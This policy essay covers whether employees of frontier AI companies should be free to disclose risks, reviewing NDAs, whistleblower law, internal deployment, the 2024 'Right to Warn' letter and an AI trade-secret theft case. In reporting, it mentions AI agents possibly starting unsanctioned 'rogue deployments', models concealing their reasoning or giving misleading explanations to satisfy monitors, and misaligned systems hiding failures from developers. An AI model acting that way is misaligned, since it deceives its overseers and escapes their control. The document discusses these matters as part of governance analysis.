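# Whether AI company insiders should be free to speak: secrecy, public knowledge and decisions about AI

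## What people inside AI companies know, and what limits their speech

AI company insiders are the current and former employees, contractors and board members of an AI company who have non-public knowledge of its work. The debate about them mostly concerns frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff at these companies learn things about unreleased systems that legislators, regulators and the public do not know, but contracts, statutes and concern for their careers discourage them from sharing this information.

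In June 2024, an open letter signed by thirteen people drew wide attention to whether AI company insiders should be free to speak. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, TIME reported. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), as the letter was titled, said that the companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. It said they had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. New laws in California, New York and the European Union have since added some obligations, but the gap in knowledge remains large.

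### What insiders know

Most obviously, insiders know what unreleased models can do. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of a language model, Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The public learned of the model by accident a month later, when Fortune (2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in an unsecured data store. Anthropic published its own account on April 7, six weeks after staff began using the model, in its *System Card* (2026), a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic withheld the model from general release at that point. It released a first model of the same class to the public in June, according to Fortune (2026).

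Anthropic's use of Mythos between February and April was internal deployment, meaning a company's use of an AI model in its own work, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because an internally deployed model is already doing useful tasks, but only for the organisation that built it. The practice is older than Mythos. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition that includes any model a company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They argue that the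 narrower definition leaves out many models that do safety-critical work inside the company.

Staff may also work with models quite different from the product customers see. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code or start training runs. It is hard to say how common such arrangements are. Stix and colleagues called their own account of weaker internal safeguards speculative, and in April 2025 they found no public evidence about internal models' permissions.

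Insiders also know about incidents. For example, OpenAI took a model out of internal use after failures that the company's tests had missed, then restored limited staff access in July 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*).

Insiders also know the test results and how much time the company allowed for testing. Before opening Mythos Preview to staff at large, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had arranged such a review. The people who did the checking can best judge whether a day was long enough. The results can also be hard for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic had long used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models fell short of dangerous research ability, but it reported that Mythos Preview did too well on them for the tasks to show this any longer. Its conclusion that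 the model could not replace its researchers rested mainly on one officer's qualitative judgement, which drew on talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic conceded that the basis for that judgement was hard to set out for others. Quite a lot of what insiders know similarly comes from months of using a model and is not recorded in any document.

Outsiders see very little of the resources that companies give to safety work. The Mythos system card says that "multiple" full-time staff had spent months trying to stop the models from making strange choices and stating false information, but it doesn't say whether that meant three people or thirty. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report, among other things, what proportion of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, which is a fair proxy for how much the company spends on being careful.

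Finally, insiders make forecasts. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses. One thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would have lowered those numbers. A sample of 18 is too small to show much about the model, but a legislator deciding how soon to act would presumably want to know that a few people close to the work held these views.

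Companies chose to publish nearly all of these examples, and one became public because a company made a mistake. The examples show what kinds of knowledge exist inside companies, but not how much more remains unpublished.

### How the knowledge travels

An employee who is worried about a model will usually start with a manager. Confidentiality agreements don't prevent this, since they restrict disclosure to outsiders, but the manager can keep the concern from going further by doing nothing. The board is above the managers, but its members depend heavily on executives for information. Hilton and colleagues complained that confidentiality left staff free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and they asked for a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board. Staff could then bypass managers, though the board could still keep the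 matter to itself.

Information can also get out through third-party evaluators, outside bodies that get access to a company's models or records to assess risk. The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to provide their most capable internal models, the reasoning text those models produce as they work, and a wide range of non-public information about how the companies use and monitor AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

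The companies kept considerable control over this route. Each could redact or anonymise its non-public information and, until it approved the use of that information, could leave the exercise without METR announcing its departure. METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Still, the companies had no right to approve the final industry-wide report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason in its account to doubt them.

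 A company with something serious to hide, however, could have walked away, and readers would never have learned that it had taken part.

Regulators get information from AI companies and from their employees. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. Each company writes its own summary and so decides what goes in it. Employees can go to a regulator directly, but their contracts and their fear of the consequences are obstacles.

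The press and the public come last, and they get most of their information from system cards and announcements that the company fully controls. An employee who talks to a journalist bypasses every gatekeeper and so runs the greatest legal risk.

### What holds people back

Some restrictions are legally enforceable bans on speech, while others only discourage it by harming those who speak, for example by hurting their job prospects. The difference matters because a legislature can void a contract term far more easily than it can change how a hiring manager feels about an applicant.

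A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing non-public information, whether or not it is damaging. A company can sue someone who breaks one. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower on grounds of public policy. But an employee cannot know beforehand what a particular court will do, so LawAI thinks even an unenforceable agreement can be a powerful deterrent. This claim is based on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement, although it is hard to imagine the uncertainty having no effect.

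Trade-secret law also applies, with or without an NDA. A trade secret is technical or business information whose value depends on rivals not having it, and someone who wrongfully discloses one can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. The design of a training method probably qualifies. An argument between two executives about whether to delay a launch is confidential but probably doesn't qualify, because a rival could seldom make money from it. An NDA typically covers both kinds of information.

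Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism of the company even when the criticism is true and uses only public facts. Someone bound by such a clause could break it by repeating a critical newspaper article with approval. A company can strengthen the clause by tying it to vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned, which is often a large part of total pay. OpenAI's exit agreements did this until 2024. Employees under such an agreement could lose their equity if they refuse to sign, or if they sign and later criticize the company.

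Publication review is a milder restriction. Staff must get approval before publishing papers or posts, and anyone who skips review breaks a workplace rule and risks discipline. The rule largely stops applying to people who leave, though they remain bound by whatever their NDA still covers.

Restricting access to AI systems within a company reduces the number of people who have anything to tell, even though it doesn't forbid anyone to speak. Stix and colleagues recommend, with good reason, that companies limit the use of their most advanced internal systems to people who need them, possibly with security clearances. These limits keep a model away from spies and rogue employees, but they also leave fewer witnesses if the company mishandles it.

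Whistleblower law mainly addresses the threat of dismissal. LawAI notes that no US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, though many statutes protect people who work in particular industries or report particular offences. State law fills some of the gaps. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting a violation of any law to the government or within the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get their job back.

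Speaking out can also damage an insider's reputation. Few companies train frontier models, and a researcher known for going public may find that none of them will hire her. No contract imposes this penalty, and a court would struggle to remedy it. All four signatories of the 2024 letter who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had already left, which hints at how seriously people take such risks. But six people are too few to generalize from, and the letter mentions fear of "various forms of retaliation" without separating lost jobs from lost money or lost prospects.

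### Dangers that break no law

In the core case of ordinary whistleblower law, an employee tells the authorities that her employer is breaking the law, and the law stops the employer from punishing her. The public benefits because the authorities can then enforce the rules, so this protection works less well when there is no rule to enforce.

In an example from LawAI, a company's own tests show that users can, with a little effort, get round a model's safeguards and obtain very effective help with making biological weapons. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. California's general whistleblower statute does not protect her unless the release violated some law or regulation. Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in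 confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a *suspected violation of law*. An employee with evidence of a danger that breaks no law could therefore lack both protections.

Other statutes use a different test. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and a similar standard protects federal employees. So legislators chose to leave this gap and could change it. California's SB 53 has already narrowed it for some safety staff.

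One argument for keeping the test strict is that illegality gives employees, employers and courts a fairly definite standard, while people can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous. LawAI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and could spread knowledge of dangerous capabilities. It suggests that legislators worried about leaks apply the broader standard to confidential reports made to a designated government office.

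The gap would matter less if regulators could themselves find dangers that break no law. When a product is public, they often have help from users who complain, researchers who probe it, journalists who write about it, and competitors who look for faults. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Regulators cannot reliably determine which models a company is running internally, what those models can do, whether staff follow the stated safety procedures, or what worrying behaviour has come up.

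Legal powers to demand information do not quite solve this, because a regulator has to know what to ask for and whom to ask. Kwon and Casper give the example of a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 that would allow the Department of Energy to request code, training data and the model itself from developers. But a company could run a powerful model internally for years without taking part in the scheme, and the department would find out only if the company released the model or an employee spoke up.

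Regular reporting helps, but it mostly provides summaries. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require companies to hand over the test data behind their quarterly filings, and neither creates a way to check the filings' accuracy. Both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining the term. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day through February and connect it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company need not have reported any of the changes separately if each looked minor at the time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar limit. Companies must report in detail on models they place on the market, but for models they keep internal, they mainly provide a high-level description of their safety procedures.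 They must also report serious incidents, but only after the incidents have occurred.

Insiders can fill part of this gap, since they see how these systems normally work as well as how they fail. But they are an unreliable source. Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowing depends on someone recognising a problem, understanding that a regulator would care about it, and accepting the risk to their career even where the law protects them.

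There are four main views on whether and how to change this arrangement. Some people hold that insiders must be free to raise concerns about risk publicly, at least where no adequate channel exists, because companies cannot be relied on to police themselves. Others hold that insiders should keep their company's confidences, because secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from attackers and valuable knowledge from rivals. A third group wants insiders to report to regulators or similar bodies through channels where the law forbids retaliation, so that the information reaches someone who can act on it without becoming public. A fourth group wants to make companies disclose what they know, so that public knowledge does not depend on an employee being brave enough to speak.

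## The view that the public must be able to hear from insiders

People who want insiders to be free to speak publicly usually start from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that its thirteen signatories published on June 4, 2024. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, in a statement the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*. Nanda signed because he thinks any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a human can, has to earn the public's trust. He sees a protected right to blow the whistle as a first step.

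### The argument of the letter

The signatories' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks. These include deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could end in human extinction.
2. Scientists, policymakers and the public can help to bring these risks down to an adequate level if they give enough guidance.
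3. AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and specially designed forms of corporate governance are not enough to change this.
4. The companies know a great deal about capabilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders don't, and outsiders can't rely on all of them to share it voluntarily.
5. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, hardly anyone except the people who work there, or used to, can make them answer to the public.
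6. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone but the company. Ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal acts, and some employees reasonably fear retaliation.

People who hold this view conclude that companies should promise not to silence or punish employees who raise concerns about risk, including those who, as a last resort, give confidential information to the public.

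The claim about corporate governance was probably the most contentious of these in 2024, since OpenAI had begun as a non-profit committed to developing AI safely. William Saunders, who signed the letter after three years on OpenAI's safety teams, gives some evidence for it in *Principles for the AGI Race*. The first draft of OpenAI's preparedness framework, a policy for measuring how dangerous its models are, did not specify whether the company would release a system rated "Critical", the highest level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI then committed not to release systems at the top two levels unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough to release, and could override the internal group that advised him.

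This account comes from one man who left in disagreement. If it is accurate, speaking up inside the company worked, but only because the executives agreed. It is also a fair example of what the signatories wanted the public to hear, because the argument over the draft contained nothing a rival could use and concerned whether a company would release something it believed could endanger humanity.

The letter's argument doesn't quite support its conclusion. Employees could be the only people able to warn the public and still be poor judges of danger, in which case their warnings might make decisions worse. The argument also needs the premise that insiders' warnings are right often enough to be worth the false alarms and leaks, which the signatories did not defend in the letter.

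### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce any agreement that bans "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with any economic benefit that has already vested.
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
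3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism". It will let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, as well as with the board, regulators or such an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information related to risk "after other processes have failed".

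The signatories qualify the promise not to retaliate by accepting that people who report concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that employees should use an anonymous process first, once there is an adequate one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Until then, they say, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public.

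The signatories conceded only that concerns should go through the process "initially", so an employee could still go public if the process failed. They also required the process to reach people outside the company. When the letter came out, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. OpenAI did not mention a regulator or an independent organisation in that reply, so the hotline and the committee would not have met the signatories' standard.

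The letter doesn't settle who decides that a process has failed. In a separate commentary, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders imagines a firm called AICorp that promises to answer every anonymous concern within 30 days. An employee called Eve files one, waits 30 days and hears nothing, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. Saunders thinks she acts well. In his contrasting case, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that gives away intellectual property. A deadline makes it easy to tell when a company has ignored a concern, but it helps much less when the company replies before the deadline that it has looked into the matter and disagrees.

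Mowshowitz thought the first three commitments should be uncontroversial but that the fourth was "asking a lot". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected more strongly, saying it would let safety staff disclose confidential material whenever they saw fit. Mowshowitz would rather keep the rule against leaking. In an extreme case, he would expect people to break the rule, accept the punishment and hope that others soften it afterwards. He calls this a duty to warn rather than a right. His approach would deter frivolous leaks, but it would also deter people with serious concerns who can't afford to lose their jobs.

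### Concerns, trade secrets and other confidential information

Much of the disagreement is about what an employee would have to reveal. Saunders distinguishes three things that company contracts often treat as one. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. Trade secrets and other intellectual property, in his definition, are details of how a company's systems work that would help a rival copy them. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

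He then matches each of the letter's commitments to the information it should cover:

| Commitment | Who may hear | Information covered, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism | Anyone | Public facts, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential |
| Anonymous process | Board, regulators and an independent organisation | Confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets |
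| Open criticism | The public, as well as those bodies | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets |
| No retaliation once other processes have failed | The public | All confidential information related to a concern |

The row on open criticism matters most in practice. In one of Saunders's examples, a company's managers say openly at work that they don't care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee who repeats this outside reveals nothing about how the technology works, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement still forbids it. A ban limited to trade secrets would allow it, and the company would lose no competitive advantage except perhaps some goodwill.

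Saunders's examples also set limits on employees. AICorp encourages staff to post once a month about how work on its safety systems is going, "warts and all". The company abuses this arrangement if it quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, because readers will then see only praise. Eve, an employee, abuses it if she uses her post to complain about her manager. Another employee misuses a whistleblower form by submitting intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping that someone will leak it.

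It is harder to decide what insiders may disclose when the trade secret is itself the danger. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its models cheaper to run but makes their written reasoning a poor guide to what they are doing. An employee who worries about this can hardly explain why without describing the method. The commitment to open criticism would let her say only that monitoring has become worse, and outsiders would have little reason to believe her. As a partial answer, Saunders wants the independent organisation to be credible enough to announce that it has received several confidential concerns, can't share the details, and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. This would alert the public to a problem without revealing the method to rivals.

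### Why tell the public and not only the government

An employee could give all of this to a regulator in confidence. People who think the public must hear it too have several reasons. The most general is about who has the right to risk other people's lives.

Saunders calls a decision high-risk if there are reasonable arguments that an option could lead to disaster. He thinks whoever makes such a decision should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and that, at the very least, some of the people involved should have no money or power at stake. He adds that people who have spent years building something and making it safe struggle to think critically about how it could go wrong. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but wants officials who say a leak would help enemies to point to a specific threat based on intelligence. He also suggests asking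 the public about hypothetical situations well before they arise, which would reveal nothing about any real system.

This reasoning supports informing the public, whatever the source. It supports speech by employees only to the extent that companies don't publish the relevant facts themselves.

Another reason is that events often move too fast for legislation, as Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks this works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. One of his examples is a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had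 been circulating privately. Wiblin reads the draft as making it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run and removing much of the states' power over AI companies. The leak may not have come from an employee. Still, a company's private lobbying is the kind of information that Saunders would call confidential but not a trade secret, and people debating AI law have an obvious interest in it.

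The most far-reaching argument is in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed the letter. He published it through the AI Futures Project, which he directs. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, a stricter definition than Saunders's, and thinks there is a good chance that a company will train it before 2030.

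Kokotajlo expects the company to keep the system secret for some months while using it to automate its own research. Its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for checking whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and selected officials will decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group will most likely end up with misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the intended ones, while believing that all is well. Some of these failures would lead a system to keep its developers from noticing them, and a single such failure could be catastrophic in a system more capable than people. Even if the group succeeded, it would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

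Kokotajlo also explains why telling the government wouldn't satisfy him. He predicts that company leaders will let the White House in on the secret early, and that the president will then see a whistleblower as a traitor. An employee who reported to the executive branch would be reporting to one of the parties keeping the secret. This is speculation about a future administration, but any arrangement where only one recipient hears the warning could fail in the same way.

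Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view because he thought openness would set off a race that someone who cut corners on safety might win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bomb, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says that security experts at leading AI companies have told him that China has probably penetrated them already. This claim is second-hand. It also concerns a state with a large intelligence service, so it is weak evidence of whether rival American companies, which may spy less well, would speed up if they knew more.

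He guessed that companies usually announce a capability 3 to 9 months after it first exists. GPT-4 was inside OpenAI for six months, which is within that range, but Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview after six weeks, which is sooner than he estimated.

Kokotajlo would keep the models themselves away from terrorists but let the public know what the latest systems can do. He proposes that, once a model passes certain benchmarks, the company should publish the best scores of its internal systems and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them. It should also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and encourage its employees to criticise that document online without having their posts vetted first. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that the same few people would still make the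 decisions. He thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks because between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower would go into checking the safety case. But he says he is not confident in the argument and is even less confident in the proposals.

In this scheme, unvetted criticism by staff can reveal what a company left out of its safety case. A safety case is the company's argument for its own conclusion, and outsiders may not notice omissions that the people who worked on the tests probably would.

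### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman describes two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice. Outsiders can see from an exit that something may be wrong, but they learn the reasons through voice.

Outsiders learn very little from a resignation at an AI company on its own, because people also resign for money, family or a better job. If a contract stops former employees from criticising the company, the public can see that a safety researcher has left but has to guess why.

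Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril" but did not say specifically why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in the New York Times that criticised the company's plans for advertising and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Readers could check Hitzig's reasons, argue with them and ask OpenAI to respond, while Sharma's letter gave them cause to worry but little to check. There's no evidence that a contract kept Sharma from saying more, and he may have preferred not to.

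Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which weakens voice among those who remain. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Saunders writes that many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up against releasing systems at the Critical level have since left. He had planned to leave quietly until OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He points out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then pressed them to sign a similar agreement, and neither the public nor the government would have heard about the dispute. Kokotajlo refused to sign his agreement, which put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

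Insiders who resign and speak out can now reach an enormous audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, states that 100 million people saw his posts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that two senior Anthropic employees then publicly confirmed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

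Marks's remark is useful because it tells outsiders something they could not easily have learned, and it reveals nothing useful to a rival. But it is only one employee's impression. Most of what Coxon and Hubinger said was opinion, which the letter's commitment on criticism would protect without requiring anyone to disclose a secret.

Current staff are more willing to put their names to such opinions than the OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter anonymously. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. The Information reports that OpenAI has also updated its rules for handling whistleblower complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps, although both companies have lobbied against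 whistleblower protection laws, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

The most specific claims still come from anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, about models the public has not seen. The sources said that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, multiple employees also worried that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, said Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly. He has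 a point, because the public cannot question an anonymous source about how often a model hid its reasoning or in what sort of test. The 2024 letter had a similar problem, as critics found it short on detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more.

### When silence is evidence

When no one on a company's staff warns the public, that is some evidence that its safety measures are adequate if the staff are free to speak, but very little evidence if a contract forbids them to. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be and what it depends on.

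Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company's safety measures are inadequate. Suppose also that staff who are free to speak warn the public with probability 0.6 if the measures are inadequate, and raise a false alarm with probability 0.1 if they are adequate. Out of 100 such companies, 20 would have inadequate measures, and staff at 12 of those would warn the public. Staff at 8 of the 80 companies with adequate measures would also warn. So 12 of the 20 warnings would be correct, and a warning would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. Of the 80 companies where nobody warns, 8 would have inadequate measures, so silence would lower the estimate to 10%.

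Now suppose that a gag makes both true and false warnings ten times rarer. A warning still raises the estimate to 60%, because the gag has cut both in the same proportion. But silence lowers it only to about 19%, almost where it started.

Suppose that delaying the model causes a loss of 30 units and removes the danger, while leaving a danger unaddressed causes a loss of 100. Delay is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 30%. With free speech, outsiders delay after a warning and go ahead after silence. Warnings come 20% of the time, so the average loss from delay is 0.2 × 30 = 6. Danger goes unnoticed 8% of the time, which adds 0.08 × 100 = 8, for a total expected loss of 14. With the gag, the same calculation gives 0.6 + 18.8 = 19.4. If nobody can speak at all, outsiders always go ahead and lose 20 on average.

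| Situation | Chance of a warning if measures are inadequate | Chance of a warning if measures are adequate | Estimate after silence | Estimate after a warning | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10% | 60% | 14 |
| Gag | 0.06 | 0.01 | 19% | 60% | 19.4 |
| Nobody can speak | 0 | 0 | 20% | n/a | 20 |
| Free speech, more false alarms | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.5% | 33% | 18.8 |
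| Free speech, still more false alarms | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% | 27% | 20 |

The gag does most harm when outsiders don't know about it. They then interpret silence as though staff were free to speak, and estimate the chance of danger at 10% when it is really 19%. This error doesn't change their decision under the earlier assumptions, where delay is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 30%. But if delay meant a loss of only 15, it would be worthwhile whenever that chance was above 15%. Outsiders who knew about the gag would then always delay and lose 15, while those who didn't know would go ahead after silence and lose 19.1 on average. Saunders says that OpenAI kept its exit agreements secret even from current employees, so people outside the company had little chance of allowing for the gag when they interpreted silence.

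The case for free speech weakens as false alarms become more common, as the last two rows of the table show. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3, a warning raises the estimate only to 33%, which barely justifies delay, and the expected loss is 18.8. At 0.4, a warning raises the estimate only to 27%, so outsiders do better to ignore warnings, and their expected loss is 20, the same as if nobody could speak.

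Let *h* be the chance of a warning when safety is inadequate and *f* the chance when it is adequate. A correct warning reduces the loss by 70, since it replaces a loss of 100 with a delay that causes a loss of 30, and safety is inadequate 20% of the time. A false alarm causes a loss of 30, and safety is adequate 80% of the time. As long as outsiders act on warnings, the expected loss is therefore 20 − 14*h* + 24*f*. If *h* is 0.6, warnings stop being worth acting on when *f* rises above 0.35.

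The example assumes that somebody with the power to delay a model will listen, and that a warning reveals nothing useful to attackers or rivals. It also assumes that the gag suppresses true and false alarms in equal proportion, although fear of punishment might deter careless people more than careful ones. With the original false-alarm rate of 0.1, this possibility does little to justify the gag, because even a gag that stopped every false alarm would do harm if it also cut the rate of true warnings from 0.6 to below about 0.43. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, such a gag would be an improvement even if the rate of true warnings fell to 0.1. Someone who thinks that most insiders' warnings are mistaken could therefore accept this reasoning and still want to keep the gag.

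## The view that confidentiality protects safety as well as business

People who want insiders to keep their company's secrets often agree with the signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI is dangerous. They disagree about who should decide what outsiders learn. An employee who releases confidential information can't take it back, and she usually can't know what rivals and foreign intelligence services already have. Her colleagues may also become more careful about what they tell each other. On this view, leaks harm safety as well as profit, because a company that can't keep secrets will struggle to keep a dangerous model away from criminals or to take its time over testing.

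The numbers used earlier to value free speech also show how harmful disclosure must be to outweigh the benefit of warnings. Staff who were free to speak warned the public 20% of the time, and the expected loss was 14 units, compared with 20 if nobody could speak. Suppose that each warning also reveals something to attackers or rivals, which adds a loss of *k*. The expected loss with free speech becomes 14 + 0.2*k*, so silence is better only if *k* is above 30, the same as the loss from delaying the model. Details of an unrepaired security hole might do that much harm, but an account of two executives arguing about a launch date almost certainly wouldn't.

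### Theft

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then set up a Chinese company of his own. In November 2023 he circulated a document that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting the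 company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Officials called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026). The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. Ding is appealing,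 and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

It is hard to say how much damage Ding did. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing, but according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026), he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when he overturned the espionage counts. The defence argued that nobody had proved Ding made commercial use of the material. Still, one employee took design secrets for almost a year, and more than four years passed between his first upload and his sentence. People who favour confidentiality can fairly conclude that punishment comes too late to protect a secret, so companies have to limit what staff can copy and be suspicious of anyone who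 copies a lot. They can add that a whistleblower gathering evidence looks much like a thief to a security team, and that thieves would have an excuse if staff could generally take documents for the public good.

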